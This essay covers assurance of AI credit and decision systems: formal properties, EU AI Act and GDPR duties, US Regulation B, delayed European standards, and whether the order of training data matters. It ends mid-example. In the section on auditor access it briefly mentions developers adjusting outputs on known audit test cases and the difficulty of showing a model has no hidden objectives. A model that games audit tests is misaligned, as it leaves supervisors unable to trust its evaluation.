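# Assuring AI decision systems: what the rules on safety, contestability, interpretability and privacy require, and what can be shown

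## Decision systems, claims and evidence

An AI decision system is a trained model together with the rules, people and procedures that turn its output into a decision about a person or into a physical action. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to screen job applications, and carmakers use them to steer and brake vehicles. Laws, standards and professional codes require those who build and run these systems to show that they are safe, that people can understand and contest the decisions, and that personal data stays protected. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system meets such a requirement. The practice is still new. *Mind the Gap*, a summary from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, describes even the criteria for accrediting auditors as still evolving.

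Suppose a lender trains a neural network on its records of past loans. The network gives each new applicant a score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. A supervisor may ask how often the system rejects people who would have repaid or approves people who cannot repay. A refused applicant may ask why she was refused and, if she thinks the refusal was a mistake, who will review it. A former customer whose loan record was used in training may ask what a stranger could learn about him by querying the network.

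Richard Pinch (2026), in *Mathematical Challenges from AI Ethics*, lists such demands as explaining why the system chose one person over another for a loan, showing that it uses no protected characteristic even by proxy, and showing that it does not use a given item of personal data or else removing that item. He argues that the tools to meet these demands do not, in general, exist, but says he would be pleased to hear otherwise. Whether he is right depends partly on what each demand is about, because the supervisor, the applicant and the former customer are asking about different mathematical objects.

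### The network and the system around it

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. It takes in an applicant as a list of input features (income, existing debt, years in the current job, missed payments) and returns a score, which the lender reads as the estimated probability that she will repay. Training sets the weights. The procedure starts from arbitrary values, computes scores for past borrowers, compares those scores with what the borrowers did, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. At no point does anybody write down a lending rule. Let D stand for the training data, A for the training procedure and f for the network that comes out, so that f = A(D). For an applicant with features x and a cut-off t, the decision is

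d(x) = approve if f(x) > t, otherwise refuse.

Suppose the cut-off t is 0.80. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) analyse a lending case of this form in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, and compare the lender's actual decision with two standards. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches what the lender would decide with perfect foresight, which is to approve exactly the people who go on to repay. It is "epistemically correct" if it matches what the lender would decide without foresight but knowing each applicant's true probability of repayment, given their true features, which is to approve those above 0.80. The actual decision can miss the second standard because the network only estimates the probability, or because the lender's files are wrong. For example, an applicant whose true probability is 0.85, but whose file contains a namesake's unpaid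 debt, may score 0.74 and be refused, which is wrong by the lender's own rule. Refusing an applicant whose true probability is 0.75 is right by that rule, even if she would have repaid. The choice of cut-off is therefore also a choice about which mistakes to tolerate, and Freiesleben and colleagues treat it as an ethical one.

The network is only one part of the system that makes the lender's decisions. *From Models to Systems*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine learning, lists as a key design choice whether the software should act on a prediction automatically or have other code, other models or people check it first. At the lender, a fixed rule might refuse anyone under 18 whatever the score, a loan officer might review everyone between 0.75 and 0.85, and an appeals desk might handle complaints. Full automation was rare in British finance in 2024. In the Bank of England's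 *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI and fully autonomous decisions in only 2%, and 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. A new survey was due in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). A result about f doesn't establish how the lender treats people, because the loan officer may approve good applicants whom the network underrated or add errors of her own.

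### From requirement to evidence

Software engineers met this gap long before machine learning, and their vocabulary carries over. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page condenses the definitions that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in 1997. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world because of the machine. Domain knowledge describes the world as it would be anyway. A specification is a property that programmers can implement directly and that supports the requirement. As Zave puts it, the environment is not merely the most important thing about requirements, it is the only thing. The relation fits on one line:

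domain assumptions + specification ⇒ requirement.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, illustrates the difference between a requirement and a specification with a door lock. The requirement is that only authorised people enter the building. A lock cannot detect whether someone is authorised, so the specification has to rely on something it can detect, and says that the lock opens when someone types a valid password. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them private. That may be true in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the building is not secure even though the lock meets its specification.

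The lender's requirement might be to refuse nobody who can afford the loan. No database records whether an applicant can afford a loan, so the specification is written in terms of scores, cut-offs and a tolerated error. To link the specification to the requirement, the lender assumes that the files are accurate and that next year's borrowers will behave like past ones. The lender then claims that this version of the system meets the specification for a stated range of applicants, and gathers evidence for that claim.

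Often the first step to fail is translating legal duties into a specification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, notes that European duties on platforms and AI providers function as specifications, although they were not written in a specification language. *MARLA* (2026), a proposal for regulatory learning under the EU's AI Act, attributes part of the problem to the split between departments. Engineers design tests from their knowledge of the system, lawyers review duties from their reading of the text, and communication is worst where the two have to meet. Formulas have also been scarce in technical work. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) mentions a catalogue of desirable properties of neural networks that states most of them only in words. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) criticises researchers who verify networks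 for often defining correct behaviour only by labelled examples and their close neighbourhoods.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's duties for high-risk systems under eleven requirements and attaches concrete checks to each. Each check is either a test, which measures how the system behaves, or a control, which confirms that a safeguard, procedure or document is in place. All seven checks under human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time, whereas five of the seven under technical robustness are tests. A lender could apparently pass every oversight check without anyone counting how many mistakes its loan officers catch.

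A precise specification can also target the wrong quantity. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) recalls a notorious case in which health costs served as a proxy for health needs. A lender that trains its network to predict "no missed payment in the first twelve months" makes the same kind of substitution. In engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the stated problem matches the needs of the world. Mathematics helps mainly with verification. The domain assumptions can also fail later. A recession changes how income relates to repayment, which is one form of distribution shift, and a network that met its specification in March may no longer serve the requirement by September.

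The remaining link is between the evidence and the claim. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Lending illustrates the second problem. A lender observes repayment only for people it approved, so a test on its loan book, however large, cannot by itself support a claim about wrongful refusals.

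### Four forms of statement

Safety concerns the behaviour of the system over all inputs, or else its rate of failure over the inputs that turn up in use. Let B be the set of unacceptable cases, say approvals in which the monthly instalment exceeds the applicant's recorded monthly income. The strict form and the statistical form are

for every x: (x, d(x)) ∉ B

Pr[(x, d(x)) ∈ B] ≤ ε, for x drawn from the operating conditions P.

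The strict form excludes failures even on combinations of features that no applicant will ever have. The statistical form allows rare failures, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies P, the range and frequency of applications for which the claim should hold.

Some demands compare applicants with one another. These are hyperproperties, which relate several runs of the network, whereas an ordinary property holds or fails on a single run, as *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) formalises the idea that similar people should get similar treatment as the requirement that d(x) = d(x′) whenever x and x′ are close. Taken literally, a lender with a cut-off cannot guarantee this if features vary continuously, because some pair of nearly identical applicants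 will score 0.799 and 0.801 and get opposite answers. For global robustness, a closely related property, the same paper allows an extra output that flags inputs near such a boundary. The lender could send those files to a loan officer. Different decisions for similar applicants are not always a fault. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two applicants who are alike except that one is 17 and the other 18.

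Interpretability, when the question is why this applicant got this score, concerns one function at one input. A common kind of explanation is a simple formula g that imitates f in the neighbourhood of her file, with coefficients that serve as attributions, scores for how much each feature contributed. Its faithfulness is a statement such as

E[(g(z) − f(z))²] ≤ η, for z drawn from near x,

where E is the average and η the tolerated discrepancy. Another kind, the counterfactual explanation, gives a nearby x′ with the opposite decision: with an income $5,000 higher, you would have got the loan. Both can be entirely accurate about a network that is wrong about the applicant, and neither formula contains anything about whether she understands what she reads. Policy texts tend not to settle which kind of explanation they want. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that they leave open whether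 it should cover one decision or the whole model, and whether it should come before or after the decision.

Privacy concerns the training procedure. Let D and D′ be two sets of loan records, identical except that one of them lacks the former customer's loan. The wish is that training on either should give nearly the same result:

A(D) ≈ A(D′), for every D and D′ that differ in one person's data.

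Training usually involves random choices, so "≈" compares two probability distributions over networks, and differential privacy makes that comparison precise. Nobody can confirm the statement by inspecting the finished f, because the statement is partly about networks that the lender never trained, using data it never had.

Contestability concerns a procedure with people in it. Huang and Grote define it as giving a person information sufficient to demand that the lender revoke a decision. They set it apart from recourse, which looks forward: advice on what to change so that the next application succeeds. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a more procedural standard, with an accessible way to challenge the decision, a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and an explanation and remedy that make sense to the person affected. Write c(i) for the correct decision about applicant i and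 R(i) for the lender's decision after she has challenged the original one. That errors are findable and reversible can then be put as

Pr[R(i) = c(i), given that d(xᵢ) ≠ c(i)] ≥ 1 − β,

where β is the share of wrong decisions that survive a challenge. R covers the deadline, the reviewer and whatever information the applicant can obtain, so no analysis of f alone will establish it.

If c(i) is defined by whether the applicant would have repaid, a refusal usually leaves no evidence of the correct answer, since there is no loan to repay. The lender's own rule is a more workable standard, and Freiesleben and colleagues identify two grounds for challenging a decision under it. One is an error in the applicant's file whose correction would reverse the decision. The other is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the developers could just as well have chosen any of 100 networks that differ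 in matters like the random starting weights, and that 30 of them approve an applicant whom 70 refuse. Whichever answer is correct, a network picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This is a reason to review the decision, but it does not show that she should have the loan. Developers and lenders have to show that a model is reliable overall, as Huang and Grote observe, but the applicant has to detect the error in her own case.

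### What an outsider can inspect

How much of this anyone outside the lender can check depends on their access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor see the weights and internal computations and train the model further. Grey-box access is somewhere between the two. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model and its development, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

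*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it works for any model and provides evidence of how the system behaves. Casper and colleagues think it is not enough for a rigorous audit, because there are far too many possible inputs to test, the auditor's choice of queries biases the result, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Both can be right, since the lender's four statements need different kinds of access. Queries are enough to confirm a counterfactual and, where true outcomes are available, to estimate a failure rate. A proof over all inputs normally starts from the model's weights. Checking the privacy statement requires the training code, and checking the contestability statement requires the appeals desk's records.

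Seth and Sankarapu have doubts about testing behaviour from outside, but they accept it as sufficient for bounds on bias and robustness. They object to using it to show that a model has no hidden objectives. Most of what a supervisor wants from a lender is evidence of bounds like those on bias and robustness. Pinch sets black-box reasoning aside because it already belongs to data science and statistics, so his claim about missing tools is much narrower than it first sounds.

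### Kinds of evidence

A proof derives a statement from a description of the network and some stated assumptions. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lists this as formal verification, the use of mathematical methods to establish whether a system satisfies given requirements. A proof covers every input that the assumptions allow, including those nobody thought to test. It cannot detect errors in the applicant's file, and *SoK* applies such evidence only to precisely stated technical obligations, not to organisational or human duties.

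A statistical estimate comes from a sample. If the lender keeps 10,000 past loans out of training and the network misjudges 200 of them, the estimated error rate is 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. According to Huang and Grote, trusting such a figure requires a large enough test set, and the cases met in use must follow the same distribution as the known data. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so it applies even when the network is opaque.

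In an experiment, someone changes one thing and compares the results. For example, the lender might give explanations to a randomly chosen half of its loan officers and count how many bad scores each half catches. Claims about what people do with a system's output need this kind of evidence, and the result applies mainly to the officers and task tested.

Records of use (complaints, appeals, audits, court judgments) show what happened to real applicants. But they are selective, because a case enters the record only when somebody notices a problem and pursues it. An applicant who was refused a loan but would have repaid it may never learn that there was a problem.

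Expert judgement is needed for questions the other evidence leaves open, such as whether next year's applicants will resemble last year's, whether a 2% error rate is tolerable, and whether the specification was right. No formula can settle these questions, and a proof or an estimate is of little use to the lender until someone has answered them. Assurance cases, the structured arguments engineers use, are largely a way to record these judgements alongside the evidence so that other people can challenge them.

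## What laws, standards and professional codes require to be shown

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate a person's creditworthiness. Under the Act, a lender that trains its own network and uses it on its own applicants is both the provider, responsible for the system's design, and the deployer, responsible for its use.

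Most of these duties do not bind the lender yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them days before they were due to apply. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The reasons given in its preamble include late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision and conformity assessment. The core requirements remain, so the lender can already read what it will have to show. The lender will also assess its own conformity, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems do this without an outside body.

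### The AI Act, clause by clause

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system exists. The provider lists "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, takes measures against them, and has to reach a point where the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It also has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it fixes beforehand. This is the statistical form of statement, a failure rate no higher than ε, with the value of ε left open. Write p for the probability that a hazard leads to harm and s for the severity of that harm. The provider has to show that

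(p, s) ∈ K, for every hazard on its list,

where K is the set of combinations it has declared acceptable. Tests can estimate p. They cannot tell the lender whether K is right, and a hazard missing from the list escapes the formula altogether.

Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The duty is owed to the deployer, so at the lender it concerns the loan officers and does nothing directly for the applicant. Documents can show part of compliance, since the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. But only an experiment with loan officers could test whether the system enables them to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

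Article 14 has the same mixture. People must be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use. An inspector can confirm that an officer is able to disregard a score or stop the system. The Act also says that overseers should be in a position to interpret the output correctly and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer because it came from a machine. If oversight is supposed to catch errors, its effectiveness comes down to two rates:

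Pr[officer overrides, given that the network is wrong]

Pr[officer overrides, given that the network is right]

The first should be high and the second low. An override button does not guarantee either, and frequent overrides do no good if the officer makes them at random.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. Accuracy is again a statistical matter, but the words about the system's life turn one statement into many. Let P_t be the distribution of applications in month t. The lender would have to show

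Pr[(x, d(x)) ∈ B] ≤ ε, for x drawn from P_t, in every month t of use.

Before launch, an organization can test an AI decision system only on data from past months. To show how the system performs after launch, it needs to monitor the system or assume a limit on how far the data distribution can shift.

On robustness, the same article says that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Read literally, this would mean comparing the lender's network with every network it could have built, which no test can do. Article 8 softens the duty by tying all these requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system, and that one has to specify which aspect of performance should hold, against which disturbances, and in which environment.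 The lender might want the error rate to hold when a tenth of the income fields are blank. It can test for this, but Article 15 doesn't say whether this is the right specification.

The cybersecurity paragraph covers attackers who tamper with the training data or craft inputs that make the model fail. It needs a different kind of statement, because an attacker picks an application that works instead of drawing one at random from the distribution P, so an average failure rate is weak evidence. The natural statement is the strict one, that no permitted change to an input flips the decision. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) aims to close the gap between the legal terms and those of machine-learning research. This work is needed because a single article of the Act calls for a bound on averages, a bound on worst cases and a forecast.

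Under Article 86, the refused applicant can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" if a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision d. An attribution for the network's score therefore provides only part of what is required, and the lender also needs a record of what the loan officer did with the score. The start date of this right is slightly unclear. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, which suggests August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are postponed.

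### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so the lender must already comply with it. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The phrase could refer to the logic of the whole model or of one person's result, and European courts have since had to decide what it covers.

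Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights are procedural, and the text sets no rate at which challenges must correct wrong decisions. A lender whose appeals desk confirms every refusal may therefore satisfy the wording even though β, the share of wrong decisions that survive a challenge, is 1. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the opening of Article 22 as a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed.

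The erasure right in Article 17 was written with records in mind. The lender must erase a customer's personal data in stated circumstances, for instance when he withdraws the consent on which the processing was based. Deleting a row from a database is easy to verify. Whether the duty also applies to the network's weights depends on whether they still contain personal data about him, and the article provides no test for that. It also does not mention the mathematical condition closest to what the former customer wants, which is that training with and without his record gives nearly the same network.

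Article 25, on data protection by design, is the most explicit of the four about trade-offs. The lender must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", given the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. Differential privacy could be one such measure, but the article does not name it, and a lender that could justify a cheaper measure might also comply.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. They allow significant automated decisions more widely than before, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. The lender has to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. So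 a British lender that wants to stay outside these rules has to show that its loan officers are meaningfully involved in its decisions. Staffing records won't show this, and the two override rates above would be better evidence, although the statute doesn't require those rates.

### American rules on credit and on bank models

The oldest and most specific of these duties comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons that "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". Telling the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. The rule still stands, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not propose changing it when it proposed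 narrowing other parts of Regulation B in November 2025.

The commentary even describes how to find the reasons. It assumes a scorecard, in which each factor earns points and the points add up. Let s_j be the points our applicant earned on factor j and m_j the average points on that factor in a comparison group. Her shortfall is

Δ_j = m_j − s_j,

and the creditor reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The commentary accepts two comparison groups: applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and all applicants. Suppose she earned 50 points for income and 20 for payment history. If applicants near the pass mark average 62 and 40, her shortfalls are 12 and 20, and payment history comes first. If all applicants average 78 and 44, the shortfalls are 28 and 24, and income comes first. With a dozen factors and room for about four reasons, which is as many as the commentary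 thinks useful, the choice of group can change what she learns.

A neural network has no s_j, because its score does not in general split into one term per factor. The commentary allows any other method that gives results substantially similar to these two, but it is unclear what that means for a model to which neither can be applied. The lender still has the same duty as it did with scorecards, so it has to choose an attribution method and defend it.

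Bank supervisors have relied on guidance, which does not have the force of law. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011, and the banking agencies revised it in April 2026. Under the 2011 text, validation meant examining whether a model's design was sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with what then happened. The text also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, independent people with enough influence to get the model changed. A bank can monitor a network that nobody understands and compare its outputs with what happened. Examining the design is harder, since a trained network may have little design to examine beyond the choice of data, architecture and training procedure.

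### What a signature vouches for

Professional codes place duties on individuals. American actuaries work under Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, *Modeling*, which the Actuarial Standards Board adopted in 2019. An actuary who relies on someone else's model, and has limited ability to find out how it works, must disclose how far she relies on it. She must also make a reasonable attempt to gain a basic understanding of its purpose, its general operation, the inputs and assumptions it is most sensitive to, and its strengths and limitations. By signing, she vouches that she has made that attempt and that the model suits the job, but she does not vouch for each output. A good record on past data does much to support what she vouches for.

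The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, advised its members in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that doctors who use AI remain responsible for decisions about their patients. A doctor who follows a system's recommendation should be ready to give a rationale, and one who departs from it should document why. Acting on the recommendation without any rationale may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. This advice is not binding by itself. A doctor can often meet it by giving her own clinical reasons, without knowing anything about how the system works. She cannot do so when the system has detected something in an image that she is unable to see, which is presumably when it would be most useful to her.

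Richard Pinch's letter of 23 January 2026 in SOTA Letters includes a demand about this kind of endorsement, alongside those about loans, proxies and personal data: "Explain why you are confident in giving personal / professional endorsement to this output". His claim that the tools do not, in general, exist applies to this demand too. He suggests that professionals, especially those whose codes have legal force, should consider carefully whether they meet their obligations when they hand decisions to such a technology.

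Pinch worded these demands himself, and some go beyond the law. The demand to "explain why this system chose person A rather than person B" requires a comparison, while Article 86 and Regulation B require only the reasons for the decision about one person. For the lender, it is trivial to answer that A scored above 0.80 and B below it, but hard to explain why f(x_A) exceeds f(x_B). As evidence, the letter is one mathematician's position, without a survey of existing tools. Pinch also qualifies his claim with "in general", so a tool that works only for scorecards or small networks would not refute it.

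### The state of the European standards

Since 1985, European product legislation under the "New Approach" has set essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, according to the European Ombudsman. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission says this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". For the lender, then, a cited standard on accuracy would largely settle what "appropriate" means.

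In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and no such standard exists yet. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the next deadline as August 2025. A presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026, which seems more likely because the request was revised only in June 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. Any comments on it would wait for the next version, so the first editions may be published with known objections unanswered.

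CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286:2026 as the first standard published in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October. It covers the quality management required by Article 17, which includes a provider's procedures for design, testing, data and incidents. Following it creates no presumption that the system is accurate, robust or open to oversight. If the lender is a bank, it gains even less from following the standard, because Article 17 already treats banks that comply with the internal-governance rules of financial law as having met most of the quality-management duty.

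The other subjects stood as follows in autumn 2026.

| Subject and article of the AI Act | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (17) | EN 18286:2026 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management (9) | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment, May 2026 |
| Logging (12) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent out for comment, May 2026 |
| Transparency (13) | prEN 18229-2 | Draft listed, with the date January 2027 |
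| Human oversight (14) | prEN 18229-3 | Under development |
| Accuracy (15) | prEN 18229-4 | German project opened August 2026, no draft listed |
| Robustness (15) | prEN 18229-5 | German project opened August 2026, no draft listed |
| Cybersecurity (15) | prEN 18282 | Under development |

The risk draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), sets out a cycle for the provider: set criteria for acceptable risk, identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, test, reduce the risk, evaluate what remains, and keep monitoring after launch. An annex covers fundamental rights, where harm is harder to count than injuries are. Article 9 leaves open how much risk is acceptable, and the draft explicitly does the same. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the lender must still choose the set K.

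iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces some of the draft's text on logging. There, traceability means that an authority can use automatic logs to reconstruct how the system was working, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Such logs could help an appeals desk establish which version of the network scored an applicant, but they would not necessarily show why it gave her 0.74.

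Until recently, the logging document included the drafts on transparency and oversight, and Part 2 of the series dealt with accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet dated July, lists separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, and none for accuracy or robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry at the German standards body, lists accuracy as a new Part 4, begun on 4 August 2026, and DIN opened a Part 5 on robustness the same day. DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract below it is about transparency. A non-binding robustness guide from the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, also refers readers to Part 2 for a subject that has since moved.

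The content of the new parts is largely open. StandICT's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector, and the abstract of the transparency part is similar. A standard for every sector can hardly set an error rate that suits both lenders and surgeons. *Lost in Vagueness* finds a similar lack of detail on robustness. The Commission requested a range of technical options to suit a system's purpose, but the planned standards do not yet go into that detail. The cybersecurity draft looks further along. StandICT's *Artificial intelligence* lists its targets as poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, which closely follows the list in Article 15.

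### Why the rules run ahead of the methods

The evidence is mixed on whether the standards are late because the mathematics is missing, which would support Pinch's case. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that Commission officials attribute the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, which is a different problem from missing mathematics. Methods of measurement do exist. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, an international draft, sets out how to use statistical methods to assess robustness. A lender could follow it and report a figure, but would still have to decide which disturbances to test and whether the figure was good enough.

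A deeper reason delegation tends to leave a gap is that a standards committee can only codify methods that practitioners already accept. Legislators can write "appropriate" and leave the committee to decide what it means, but the committee can pass that question only to the provider. The risk draft reflects this limit in its definition of the state of the art, which rests on consolidated findings and accepted good practice and need not include research that is still experimental. If no accepted method exists for a duty, the committee can wait, or it can prescribe a process of planning, choosing criteria, keeping records and reviewing. This probably helps explain why quality management came first and accuracy and robustness are last, although the reshuffled numbering and a heavy workload may account for some of the order.

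The second mismatch is that the legal duties and the technical methods cover different things. Article 14 concerns the network together with the people who oversee it, while Article 86 and Regulation B concern the individual applicant. Most technical methods assess the network alone or average over many applicants. If tests show that the network misjudges 2% of cases, the lender knows a good deal about its loan book, but it knows almost nothing about whether a particular applicant was misjudged until somebody reviews her file.

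In Pinch's view, the people drawing up requirements are leading the way, and far fewer people are building the tools to meet them. Drafting a requirement is quicker than building a tool, and a legislature can do it without knowing whether a method exists. Pinch uses the question of whether a network would behave the same if its training data had come in reverse order as a test problem, meant to show how little theory there is to draw on.

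### Reasonable care and its limits

A lawyer may reply that this argument misreads statutes, in which open wording is a deliberate technique. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes laws that fix their content before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from laws that leave a court to fix it afterwards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. (Lawyers call the second kind "standards", which are unrelated to the CEN and CENELEC documents of that name.) Open wording makes sense when situations vary too much for one number to suit them all, and AI systems vary a great deal. On this view, "appropriate" requires the lender to take reasonable care, rather than standing in for a theorem that nobody has proved yet, and a judge can recognise reasonable care without a proof.

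Recent legislative drafting supports the reply. The European Parliament and Council used the omnibus to ban systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, including systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output "or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The legislators therefore accepted a demonstrated reduction even for an outright ban.

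Kaplow's reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion, because he argues that working out a law's content in advance is worthwhile when the same conduct recurs often, and credit scoring decisions are made by the million in much the same form. Reasonable care can also require more than common practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radio receivers that would have warned of a storm, although most owners at the time did not have them. A lender that follows the accepted state of the art therefore has a good defence, but perhaps not a complete one.

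Pinch himself considers a related reply, that doctors trust an MRI scanner without understanding the mathematics that turns its signals into a picture, so they should be able to trust an AI system's reading of that picture. He calls this a fair point, but answers that the scanner is backed by published science, a profession that validates its use, and regulators who prescribe the limits within which it is reliable. Most applications of AI, he says, lack some or all of this support. This answer brings him closer to the lawyers than his headline claim suggests. The individual doctor needs no proof if she can rely on others who have checked the system, so the disagreement is then about whether anyone has checked the one she is using.

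How much reasonable care helps the lender depends on the clause. It helps a great deal under Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act and Article 25 of the GDPR, which set requirements in terms of what is acceptable, appropriate or possible. It helps much less where the law specifies a result for one person. If the applicant's notice gives "income" as the principal reason but her payment history decided the matter, the reasons are wrong, however carefully the lender chose its attribution method. Regulation B excuses inadvertent clerical or mechanical errors, but the lender would find it hard to defend a method that systematically picks the wrong factor as an error of that kind.

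## Whether the order of training data changes the system

Reversing the order of the training records is about the smallest change a lender could make to its training procedure, because the records themselves stay the same. Richard Pinch's test problem in SOTA Letters is to train one decision engine on a data set and a second on the same data in reverse order, and to show that the two are functionally the same. He writes that when he presented the problem at a conference, most people who commented thought the answer was obvious, but they disagreed about what it was.

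Many training programs first shuffle the records at random. Reversing a random shuffle gives another equally likely shuffle, so networks trained in either direction have the same average properties, such as their mean error rate. But those averages describe the training procedure, and our applicant is assessed by one particular network. For some models, order makes no difference at all. If the lender fits a simple scorecard by minimising an error that has a single lowest point, and runs the fit to the end, the fit reaches that point whatever the order. A neural network's error has many low points, and the order of the records can affect which one training reaches.

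Pinch thinks that nobody can make principled claims about how such a system behaves in practice without the understanding needed to solve his problem. The lender will retrain its network when new loans come in, delete records and update its software, and each of these is a bigger change than reversing the order of the training data. If nobody can say what a reversal does, evidence gathered on one network applies only to that network. Pinch's claim seems too strong for a finished network, which an auditor can test without asking what another order would have produced, but it is much more convincing for claims meant to hold after retraining.

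He says an answer would have to cover the optimisation algorithm and its loss landscape (the error as a function of the weights), how to measure the distance between sets of weights, what counts as similar behaviour, how that distance relates to that similarity, and the effects of hardware arithmetic.

### A model with one weight

Order can matter even in a model with a single weight θ, which predicts θx for an input x. Suppose training has two stages. Stage A contains one example, x = 1 with the correct answer y = 1, and stage B contains x = 1 with y = 0. Staged ridge regression fits each stage in turn, with a penalty μ for moving away from the weight θ_prev that the previous stage left behind. Each stage minimises

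(xθ − y)² + μ(θ − θ_prev)².

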